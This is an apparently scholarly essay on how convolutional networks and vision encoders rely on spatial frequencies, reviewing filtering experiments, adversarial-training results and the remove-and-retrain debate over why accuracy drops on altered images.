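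Training on all three versions nearly closed the CIFAR-10 gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network anything deeper about objects. They think it more likely that the network learned only to tolerate those particular filters, much as training on one kind of adversarial example protects only against that kind. They may be right, but this makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because they treat a gap as evidence of superficial learning and attribute the absence of a gap to tolerance of the filters. Testing the network on a filter not used in training would have helped to show whether it had learned more about objects or only to tolerate the filters it was trained on.

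The table shows only that a CNN trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures classifies much worse when the frequencies above radius 11 are removed, even though a CNN of the same design can do nearly as well without them if trained on pictures filtered the same way.

### Accuracy at each cut-off

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at the same radius of 11 and found 78.1% accuracy, within two points of the 2017 result.

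Jo and Bengio did not test high-pass pictures. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, cut the spectrum at several radii and tested networks on both sides of each cut. Their ResNet-18, trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, gave these results:

| Cut-off radius | Coefficients in the low-pass picture | Low-pass accuracy | High-pass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
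| 4 | 5% | 15.9% | 84.2% |
| 8 | 19% | 33.8% | 45.4% |
| 12 | 43% | 83.0% | 23.6% |
| 16 | 78% | 91.5% | 10.2% |

With a cutoff at radius 8, the network classifies fewer than half the images correctly under either the low-pass or the high-pass filter, although a similar network scores about 95% on unfiltered images. It classifies images well only when they keep most of the frequencies between radius 4 and radius 12. Accuracy is 16% on the coarsest patches alone and no better than chance on the finest detail alone.

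Accuracy depends heavily on the direction of the test. In the crossed tests of the last section, a network trained on high-pass pictures at radius 4 scored 20% on ordinary ones, while a network trained on ordinary pictures scores 84% on those same high-pass pictures. For the low-pass half, accuracy was higher in the crossed test (62%) than in the shifted test (16%), where the network is trained on ordinary pictures. No single one of these accuracies measures how much predictive information either half contains.

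Another experiment by Lin and colleagues bears on how much information CIFAR-10 has above radius 12. They combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class, and gave each hybrid the label of the high-frequency source, so the low frequencies no longer indicated the label. A network trained on these hybrids scored 64% on high-pass versions of the ordinary test pictures at radius 12, compared with 16% for their ordinary ResNet-50. It scored under 10% on low-pass versions.

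The frequencies above radius 12 contain enough predictive information for at least 64% accuracy, but a network trained in the ordinary way cannot use most of it to classify images. At radius 16, even the network trained on hybrids scored only 11%.

Yedla and Dubey found the same steep decline on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian filters. With their widest low-pass filter, their ResNet-50 scored 91% at a blur of half a pixel, 26% at one pixel and 16% at one and a half pixels. They ran the same tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, where a ResNet-101 scored 71% on unfiltered images. Its accuracy fell to 59%, 44% and 26% at the same three blurs. With high-pass filters, it scored between 1% and 47%, depending on the settings.

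Doubling the training set by adding a randomly filtered copy of every picture raised accuracy under the strongest blur from 16% to 83% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 50% on TinyImageNet. On the high-pass setting that had been hardest for the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy rose from 14% to 85%. Accuracy on unfiltered pictures fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and one and a half on TinyImageNet.

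### The eight pictures of Wang and colleagues

The best-known illustration seems to contradict these averages. Haohan Wang and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on the eight CIFAR-10 pictures mentioned in the last section and on low-pass and high-pass versions of each, split at radius 12. The network labeled the originals and the faint high-pass versions correctly but got the low-pass versions wrong. They write that the high frequencies almost entirely determine the prediction for these examples.

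The researchers selected the eight pictures because they show this effect. In a 2020 blog post about the work, Haohan Wang says the effect appears in about 600 images, which is about 6% if he was counting over the 10,000 test pictures.

The ResNet-18 of Lin and colleagues misclassifies 17% of low-pass pictures and correctly classifies 24% of high-pass pictures at the same radius. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 4% of pictures, or 400, would show both. The observed 600 is not far above that, though the comparison is loose because the two networks were trained differently. Some of the 24% are also correct by luck, since a network that labels every nearly black picture "ship" will be right about the ships.

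The opposite pattern, where the network classifies the low-pass version correctly and the high-pass version incorrectly, is far more common. Given the same two accuracies, it must hold for at least 59% of the test pictures. The eight examples show that a network *can* classify a picture correctly from detail that people barely see and incorrectly from what they do see, but they are a poor guide to how it treats a typical picture. Wang writes in the post that he does not think CNNs tend towards high frequencies, only that nothing in their training gives them a reason to use low frequencies alone.

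Wang and colleagues also considered whether the high-pass parts might be just noise. They split the pictures again using singular value decomposition, a standard denoising method that separates a picture's dominant patterns from its minor ones, and found far fewer pictures with the same behaviour. They conclude that the network picks up more than random noise, and the 64% result from the hybrid training set supports this.

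Wang and colleagues extended the test to object detection, in which a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Their detector's mean average precision was 35.6 out of 100 on 5,000 photographs. With a cut-off radius of 128, it fell to 27.5 on low-pass versions and 10.7 on high-pass versions. In 1,684 of the photographs, the detector detected some objects better after the low-pass filter, which they interpret as another difference between networks and people. But almost any alteration of a picture will raise some detection scores and lower others, so the count is weak evidence about frequency until it is compared with the count for a different alteration.

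### What networks learn first

A CNN can reach near-perfect accuracy on a training set with randomly shuffled labels, but only by memorising individual pictures. This raises the question of why it learns general patterns when the labels are real. Wang and colleagues investigated whether the frequencies in the images could explain this. They trained one ResNet-18 on true CIFAR-10 labels for 100 passes through the training set, and another on shuffled labels for 300, which it needed to reach a comparable training accuracy. Throughout training, they tested both networks on low-pass copies of the training pictures.

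After a single pass through the training data, the network trained on true labels correctly classified about 40% of the copies filtered at radius 4. The network trained on shuffled labels barely learned any of them. Wang and colleagues think that a network trained on true labels picks up low frequencies first and adds high ones later to raise its accuracy, while one trained on shuffled labels treats both alike.

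The first half of this interpretation has good support. Lin and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 during training and measured how strongly a small change to the images at each frequency would affect the network's error. This sensitivity initially peaked at low frequencies, but the peak moved to high frequencies within about 20 passes through the training data and stayed there for the remaining 180. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 passes.

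The evidence for the second half is weaker. To memorise a picture with an arbitrary label, a network has to tell it apart from thousands of similar ones, and almost any strong distortion would then stop the network from recognising it. A blurred cat, by contrast, may still resemble cats in general. A network that memorises would therefore be expected to fail on blurred copies whether or not it treats all frequencies alike, and the comparison includes no high-pass copies that might show whether it does.

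Wang and colleagues also conjecture that networks learn low frequencies first because people label images by their coarse content. This would make low frequencies more reliably linked to the labels, so learning them would reduce the network's error fastest. Lin and colleagues tested this, perhaps unintentionally, with hybrid pictures whose low frequencies had no useful link to the label. The network still started with the low frequencies, but moved on to the high ones sooner. When Lin and colleagues instead added energy at high frequencies, early learning shifted toward those frequencies, whether or not the added detail depended on the class. A network therefore seems to start with whichever frequencies are strongest in the pictures, and their usefulness for predicting the label affects learning later.

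Wang and colleagues found that networks trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network to a standard spread during training, did better on high-pass images than networks without it. They suggest this is because high-frequency content is normally too faint for a network to learn from easily, and the rescaling amplifies it. Consistent with this, batch normalisation sped up training least when the training images contained only the lowest frequencies.

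They report a similar effect for mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures. In later tests, Lin and colleagues got 13% accuracy on high-pass pictures with mixup and 16% without it at radius 12, but 42% with it and 41% without it at radius 8. The accuracy of their ordinary networks at radius 12 varies from 16% to 27% between experiments, so differences this small can't show that mixup raises or lowers accuracy on high-pass pictures.

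### Does using high frequencies cost robustness?

Wang and colleagues build a formal argument on their eight pictures. Let α be 1 when the network f, with learned weights θ, gives the correct label y, and 0 when it does not. Its accuracy is the average of α over n pictures:

$$A(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Its adversarial robustness is the same average, but for the worst version x′ of each picture within a distance ε of the original:

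$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{d(x',\,x_i)\le\varepsilon}\alpha\big(f(x';\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The argument's first premise, A1, is the assumption from the last section that people perceive only the low-frequency part x_l. The second, A2, is that removing the high frequencies changes the network's answer for at least one picture, so that f(x; θ) ≠ f(x_l; θ). It follows that the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that picture whenever ε is larger than the distance between x and x_l. The paper leaves out the short proof. If the network is right about x, then by A2 it is wrong about x_l. Since x_l lies within the permitted distance, the worst case is a wrong answer.

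The proof is valid, but it shows much less than a general trade-off. Nearly every network satisfies A2, which requires only one picture, and the conclusion applies only to that picture. The proof also doesn't depend on frequency. It still works if we replace x_l with any other altered picture, such as a slightly rotated one, as long as the network changes its answer and a person would not. A1 is needed only to make the network's changed answer count as a mistake.

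The condition on ε also excludes most attacks that researchers study. Under the inverse-square law, a low-pass filter at radius 12 removes about an eighth of a picture's energy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical pixel changes by about 0.07, and pixels near edges change more. For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 0.03. A typical low-pass picture is well outside that limit, so the result does not apply to it.

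There would be a real trade-off only if classifiers also lost accuracy without the high frequencies. In Jo and Bengio's matched test, the loss was at most two points on CIFAR-10 at radius 11.

There is better evidence in the networks themselves. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it, so that it learns to resist them. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained this way have smoother kernels in their first layer. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a CNN slides over the picture, and it is smooth when neighbouring weights are similar, in which case it averages nearby pixels and lets little fine detail through. They then smoothed the kernels of finished networks by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours:

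$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal{N}(i,j)}\rho\,w_{h,k}$$

The table shows accuracy with ρ = 1 on ordinary pictures and under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
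| Ordinary training, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarial training, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 22 points and raises its robustness by 8, while adversarial training lowers accuracy by 15 points and raises robustness by 40. If high frequencies were the main source of the weakness, suppressing them should have helped far more. In his blog post, Wang similarly calls the gains marginal and describes high frequencies as one cause of adversarial weakness among others. He adds that filtering the input images stops most attacks, but mainly because it masks the gradient attackers use to find harmful changes.

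*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found the same association in much larger models. CLIP, a caption-matching model like OpenCLIP, also develops low-pass kernels in its first layer when researchers train it to resist attacks. But the robust version also differs in a way unrelated to frequency. Its early attention patterns, which determine the parts of a picture it draws on, hardly vary with the input. Their average similarity is 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

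Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarial changes concentrate at whichever frequencies the attacked network is most sensitive to, and these are not always high frequencies. When they trained a network to be sensitive mainly to middle frequencies, the adversarial changes concentrated there.

A bias towards high frequencies may be associated with better performance, except under adversarial attack. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They measured each network's accuracy on filtered ImageNet images at cut-offs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, divided it by the network's accuracy on unfiltered images, and averaged the ratios into a low-frequency and a high-frequency bias. They were surprised to find that high-frequency bias correlated with generalisation, which they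 tested on new photographs, corrupted images, drawings and adversarial attacks. No single bias explained the results on all of these tests, and robustness to attack was only weakly related to performance on most of the others. The correlation can't show that using high frequencies improved generalisation.

### Networks that keep their accuracy on blurred pictures

Adversarial training substantially changes a classifier's accuracy on filtered images. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested ResNet-18 networks on filtered versions of Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. They measured each network's accuracy only on the images it had classified correctly before filtering.

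| Network | Low-pass | High-pass | Random filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.8% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary training, underfitted | 14.5% | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 71.1% | 3.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures from 83% to between 66% and 79%, depending on its strength. The underfitted network, which scores 69% on ordinary pictures, is a control for whether any weaker network would behave the same way on filtered ones. It is no better on low-pass pictures than the network that scores 83%, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain how adversarially trained networks behave on filtered pictures.

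The scoring rule slightly favors the adversarially trained network, which classified fewer of the unfiltered pictures correctly. Over all the test pictures, it would still get at least 47% of the low-pass versions right. The ordinary network's 15.8% is equivalent to about 13% of the whole set, plus any pictures it got right only after filtering. Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks depend more on low frequencies, and they connect this with other tests in which such networks relied on shape more than texture. They don't give the cut-off radius of their filters, so their percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies.

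Krishnamachari and colleagues tried a more direct way to make a network favour low frequencies. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

The first term is the usual classification error. P_k is the share of the network's sensitivity that falls at radius k, where sensitivity means how much the error would change with a small change in the picture. N is the width of the picture in pixels, and λ, which they set to 0.5, is the weight of the penalty. They compared the resulting ResNet-50 with others on low-pass CIFAR-10 pictures:

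| Training | Unfiltered | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| With random noise added to the pictures | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Penalty on high frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

At radius 5, only 8% of the coefficients remain. The ordinary network classifies 18.6% of these images correctly, which is not far above guessing, while the penalised network classifies 78.3% correctly. Three other CNN designs gave similar results at this radius, with accuracies of 16% to 24% for the ordinary networks and 67% to 69% for the penalised ones.

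The choice of radius favours the penalised network, though. For an image 32 pixels wide, N/6 is 5.3, so the penalty applies to every frequency from radius 6 up. A low-pass filter at radius 5 removes almost exactly the frequencies that the penalty trained the network not to use. The result confirms that the penalty works. It also gives a lower bound on how much information about the class the lowest 8% of the coefficients contain, and that bound is far higher than the ordinary network's score would suggest.

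On CIFAR-10 the penalised network loses eight points of accuracy on unfiltered pictures, but this loss almost disappeared when Krishnamachari and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 classes of ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. The ordinary network scored 84.6% on unfiltered pictures and 54.2% at radius 20, where about 2.5% of the coefficients remain. The penalised network scored 84.4% and 67.8%. Adversarial training did not help at that radius (54.3%), although it had on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. A network trained to spread its sensitivity evenly over the spectrum had the highest accuracy on unfiltered pictures, 88.5%, and also scored 65.3% at radius 20, so on these pictures a network could tolerate blur better without losing ordinary accuracy.

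### Large pretrained models

Most of these networks are small by present standards and were trained on a single labelled dataset. OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, lost only six points of accuracy when Wolff and colleagues applied a 2.5-pixel blur, which passes little above 30 cycles per image. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 30 points with a hard cut-off at 20 cycles per image. The larger training set cannot be credited with the whole difference, because the tests differed in other ways. OpenCLIP had only 16 broad categories to choose from, and many of its test images were already distorted before they were blurred.

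OpenCLIP showed a stronger preference for shape after the images were blurred. This preference is calculated only from images for which the model named either the object with that shape or the one with that texture. A filter that destroys texture can therefore raise the preference for shape without making the model any better at recognising shapes.

High-pass results for current models come from a mixed design. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on four pretrained encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The encoders had learned from ordinary pictures and stayed fixed. On top of each, the researchers trained a simple classifier with 16 filtered pictures per class and tested it on pictures with the same filter. With only the frequencies from 32 cycles per image upwards, accuracy was:

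| Encoder | High-pass accuracy | Share of its unfiltered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

The two DINO encoders learned from pictures alone, while SigLIP and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* attributes the lower scores of SigLIP and CLIP to their encoding less fine detail. That would fit with DINOv3's largest advantage over SigLIP, 12 points on a set of aircraft models that differ only in small features. However, the small classifier was trained on the same kind of filtered images used in the test, while the encoder beneath it was not. CLIP's lower score could therefore mean that it discards fine detail even from ordinary pictures, or only that its output becomes less orderly when the coarse content is missing.

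## Why an accuracy drop on filtered images may not show what a model uses

The doubt about CLIP's score applies to every test under distribution shift, but researchers often treat an ordinary network's accuracy on filtered images as evidence of which frequencies it uses. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that as high-pass filters get harsher, accuracy falls more slowly on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, and that the reverse holds for low-pass filters. It infers that the SVHN network learned mainly low-frequency features, while the CIFAR-10 network's features are more spread out across frequencies. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) builds the same inference into its measure, which rates a model as more reliant on high frequencies if its accuracy still rises steeply when a low-pass filter that already passes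 a lot of detail is loosened slightly.

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The filter removes only band B.
2. Nothing else that matters to the model changes.
3. Accuracy falls.
4. So the model relied on band B.

People also use the argument in reverse, concluding from steady accuracy that the model did not rely on B. Step 3 is a measurement, and step 1 holds for a sharp mask if the filtered image is not clipped. Step 2 is much harder to defend because filtered images are off-distribution, and a network can fail on unfamiliar images for reasons unrelated to anything it learned from the missing band.

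### Two toy classifiers

Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, the strength of its low band and the strength of its high band, and that classes 1 and 0 are equally common. The low band is 2 in class 1 and 0 in class 0. The high band is 1 in every picture, so it does not help tell the classes apart. A classifier adds the two numbers and answers "class 1" if the sum exceeds 2. The sum is 3 in class 1 and 1 in class 0, so the classifier is always right.

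When a filter deletes the high band, the sums fall to 2 and 0. Neither exceeds 2, so the classifier outputs "class 0" every time, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A researcher following the four steps would conclude that the classifier told the classes apart by their high band. That is impossible, because the high band is 1 in every image and only the low band differs between the classes. Accuracy drops because the classifier's threshold is right only when the high band is present. Deleting the low band also gives 50%, because every sum is then 1, so the test doesn't distinguish the useful band from the useless one. I'll call this the brittle classifier.

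Accuracy can also stay the same when a filter removes a band the model uses. For example, a classifier might add one value from the low-frequency band to one from the high-frequency band and answer "class 1" if the sum exceeds 1. If both values are 2 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, the sums are 4 and 0. Removing either band leaves sums of 2 and 0, so every answer is still correct. Anyone who took unchanged accuracy to mean that the removed band has no influence would conclude that neither band has any, although the classifier uses both and nothing else.

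This kind of redundancy is probably common in photographs. A sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies, so the outline of a truck appears in several neighbouring bands. Jo and Bengio's matched test also suggests redundancy, because a network trained without the frequencies above radius 11 lost at most two points of accuracy.

### What else changes when a band goes missing

Deleting a band sets its coefficients to zero, which leaves the picture with no energy in that band. Almost every photograph has some energy in every band, just as every picture in the brittle classifier example has a high band of 1, so a network trained on photographs has rarely had to classify a picture with an empty band. Zero is neutral only in the sense that the average coefficient over a large collection of photographs is close to zero at most frequencies, because the crests of a given wave fall in different places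 in different photographs.

A sharp mask also adds ringing. A gradual mask mostly avoids this, but it violates step 1 by letting through some of the band it is meant to remove. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) compared the two kinds of mask in a different task, where networks had to identify which collection a filtered photograph came from. It suggests that leakage past the cut-off helps to explain the high accuracy on pictures from a gradual high-pass filter. With the sharp high-pass filter, accuracy was higher at a cut-off of 150 than at 115. Extra information in the pictures can't explain this, because the higher cut-off leaves strictly fewer frequencies.

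High-pass filtering also removes an image's average brightness and most of its contrast, which low-pass filtering mostly preserves. A network that fails on high-pass images may have relied on the missing coarse content, or it may do poorly on any low-contrast image.

These changes also alter the network's internal values. After training, batch normalisation normally rescales these values using averages and spreads stored from the training images, but filtered images produce different averages and spreads. Later layers then receive values that are too high, too low or too close to zero, much as the threshold of 2 was wrong once the high band was removed.

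*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis, gives an example of how lopsided the effect can be. Its filtered images kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of each CIFAR-10 picture's discrete cosine transform coefficients, which removed detail finer than about eight cycles per image horizontally or vertically. An ordinary network scored 27.45% on these images, while a network trained only on them lost only about 3% when tested on ordinary pictures.

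The thesis attributes the low score to ordinary networks having decision boundaries in the high frequencies, meaning that changing only those frequencies can change the class a network assigns to a picture. This finding is about sensitivity, and a classifier can be sensitive to a band that doesn't help it recognise anything. For example, lowering the brittle classifier's high-band number from 1 to 0 changes half its answers, although that band never helped it recognise pictures.

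### Default answers on unfamiliar pictures

When the brittle classifier fails, it answers "class 0" to everything. Real networks can do something similar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to drift towards one constant prediction. They call it the optimal constant solution:

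$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

Here y_i are the N training labels, and 𝓛 is the error that training minimises. The formula gives the single prediction that would have the lowest error if the network had to use it for every image. For a classifier, the probabilities in this prediction match the class proportions in the training set, so on CIFAR-10 each class gets 10%.

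Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming values by its weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Kang and colleagues measured the size of the multiplied part in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that in the later layers it shrank as they rotated the pictures further or added more noise. The incoming values no longer lined up with the directions the weights respond to. The biases, which are the same for every picture, then dominated the output. When the researchers computed the output from the biases alone, it was close to the optimal constant solution.

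The drift appeared across eight datasets, including text, but not for adversarial examples. Kang and colleagues did not test frequency masks, so applying their finding to filtered images is an extrapolation, though filtering does produce the kind of unfamiliar input they describe.

In an earlier study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), networks and people sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories. A noise width of 0.1 lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0% and people's from 80.5% to 75.1%. At a width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two early CNNs, defaulted to "bottle" for practically every picture, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories even when they could see very little.

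The favourite category usually differed between networks and between experiments, and it did not simply match the most common categories in the training set. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Kang and colleagues, who compared whole lists of probabilities, while the 2017 study recorded only the most probable category. If a network's probabilities are almost equal, a tiny fixed difference in the biases can make the same category the most probable every time.

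In filtering experiments, accuracy near chance may reflect little more than a model falling back on a default class. This fallback also distorts results for single classes, because the default class gets high true positive and false positive rates even if the model uses none of the remaining frequencies.

### The same dispute over deleted pixels

Researchers who study explanations of neural networks have debated the same problem for deleted pixels rather than filtered frequencies. Many of their tools produce an importance map, which ranks an image's pixels by how much they contribute to the network's prediction. A common way to test a map is to delete the top-ranked pixels and measure how fast accuracy falls. A faster fall is supposed to indicate a better map.

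A model can lose accuracy on altered images mainly because they are unlike the images it was trained on, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks of the same design, trained from scratch on pictures altered this way, scored 63.53%. Lost information can therefore explain at most 13 of the 76 points that the ordinary network lost, and unfamiliarity has to explain the other 63.

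Their remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. For each importance method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five new ResNet-50 networks on each altered dataset. If a ranking is good, even the new networks should classify poorly. Three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) had seemed to work without retraining, but with it they did no better than a random ranking or a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

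In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet images and examined the wrong predictions of a standard ResNet-50. As they removed more patches, the model increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image removed, most predictions had little to do with the original object. Predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. The researchers call this missingness bias: the network responds to the marks left by the deletion as if they were content.

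A vision transformer (ViT) made the comparison possible because it allows cleaner deletion. A ViT cuts the picture into patches and processes them as separate items, called tokens, so researchers can leave tokens out altogether. With half the patches removed, the ViT's answers still covered the classes evenly, and when an answer changed, it usually stayed close to the original. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) illustrates the same contrast with partly masked pictures that ViTs get right and a ResNet-50 gets wrong.

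A frequency can't be removed by leaving out tokens, because a single wave runs across the whole picture and so through every token. Jain and colleagues came closest to a frequency filter when they filled the missing patches with a blurred copy, which is low-pass filtering applied to part of the picture. The ResNet still showed missingness bias, though less than with a plain colour. They also point out that a blurred patch isn't really missing, since they could roughly tell what many pictures showed even after blurring the whole of each one.

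The bias made it hard to judge any explanation of the ResNet. Jain and colleagues used importance maps from LIME, which switches regions of an image on and off and records the effect. Deleting the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as deleting regions at random. After they retrained the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out, its own map did better than the others. Filters could similarly hide a difference between important and unimportant frequency bands.

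Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject Hooker and colleagues' explanation of why. Hooker and colleagues had argued that without retraining, one can't tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the distribution shift or from the lost information. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model there aren't two separate causes to distinguish, because replacing the features caused the change in the model's output. They argue that asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

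One objection is that a model's output on an input unlike its training data depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers that training started from. An importance score computed from that output partly reflects those accidents, though people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data. For example, suppose a language model is trained to judge single words as positive or negative, and the word is deleted by replacing it with a special "mask" symbol that never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for a symbol it was never trained on.

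This seems right for frequency filters too. Removing the high band does cause the brittle classifier's answers to change, which is clear without retraining it. But that doesn't show that the classifier had learned to treat the high band as evidence for class 1.

### What retraining fixes and what it loses

A matched test applies the remove-and-retrain method to a frequency band. This eliminates the shift between training and test images, because both are now filtered the same way. But the retrained network has never seen the deleted band and had to learn from what was left. In the altered MNIST experiment that Yin and colleagues describe, a network retrained without the telltale pixel would presumably learn the digit's shape and score well. The test would then fail to show that the original network relied only on that pixel.

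Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, they say, the deleted inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may have contained the same information, and only deleting more inputs can show which. In the redundant classifier, other inputs contained the same information.

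Their own artificial data show how far the two models can come apart. Each example consists of 16 numbers, given by

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to inputs of 16 numbers each. The label y depends on the sign of z, and only the first four numbers depend on z because the vector **a** is zero everywhere else. The term **d**η is noise that all 16 numbers share, and **ε** is separate noise for each one. When they deleted the 12 uninformative numbers first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it stayed level until they began to delete the four informative numbers. They take this as proof that retraining gives the correct result.

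Retraining correctly shows that the other 12 numbers aren't needed for prediction, but the original fitted model probably did use them. They contain the shared noise η almost undisturbed, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the four informative numbers. Removing them without retraining breaks this subtraction, whereas a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative numbers alone. The test without retraining is therefore arguably the better guide to what the fitted model relies on. A band of image frequencies could be used in the same way, for instance by indicating how bright or noisy a picture is.

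Later work found other faults in retraining. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) tested deletion benchmarks on problems where the important features were known, and reports that ROAR and a related pixel-deletion method failed to identify them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a newer version for a 2026 workshop) finds a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry the importance maps are. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) found on MNIST that deleting features, with or without retraining, gave different results from replacing them with uninformative values from the same distribution as the data.

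Hase and colleagues propose a compromise called counterfactual training. They add to each batch of training texts a copy with the same labels but most of the words deleted at random, and then explain the model trained this way. The training lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with deleted words by up to 22.9 points. The choice of filler then hardly mattered, though it had made a difference of more than ten points for some ordinary models.

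Training on filtered and unfiltered pictures together, which closed Jo and Bengio's gap, is the equivalent for frequencies. In that light, the training seems more like the removal of a confounder than a superficial fix. The benefit may extend beyond the filter used in training. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* took a network trained on blurred and sharp pictures and tested it on band-pass pictures, which contain only a middle range of frequencies and were not in its training data. The network recognised them over a broader range of frequencies than the comparison networks did.

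Counterfactual training can't explain a network already trained on ordinary images. It may also change what the network relies on, because removing a frequency band from many training images encourages the network to learn alternatives to it.

### Conclusions that survive the objection

Jo and Bengio defend their method by arguing that people can still recognise the filtered pictures. In support, they note that networks trained on filtered CIFAR-10 pictures came within one or two points of the best score on unfiltered ones, so the two sets can't be very different. They also admit that their filters leave visible artifacts. The random mask distorts some colours because it removes different frequencies from the red, green and blue channels.

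If people can recognise the filtered images, the images still contain enough information to identify the object, and a network that misclassifies them has missed it. This supports the claim that networks and people generalise differently, but not a claim about which frequencies the network uses, because images that people can recognise may still be unlike the images the network was trained on. Jo and Bengio themselves call it unfair to compare a CNN with a person, who has seen a far greater variety of lighting and viewpoints.

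Comparisons between models are more reliable than a single model's accuracy drop. If two networks receive the same filtered images, the ringing and lost contrast are the same for both, so a difference in score must come from the networks. In Zhang and Zhu's results, an adversarially trained network scored far higher than an ordinary one on low-pass images, well below it on high-pass images, and about the same on randomly filtered images. If the adversarially trained network were merely better at tolerating strange images, it should have scored higher on all three.

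This supports the relative claim that adversarial training shifts a network towards low frequencies, but not the absolute claim that the ordinary network's accuracy of 15.8% on low-pass pictures measures how little it uses low frequencies. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) propose a similar relative hypothesis, that models trained to resemble brains owe part of their robustness to a stronger preference for low frequencies. Even the relative claim needs some care, because the same picture can disturb one network's internal values more than another's. That alone could explain a difference under a single filter if there is no reversal under another.

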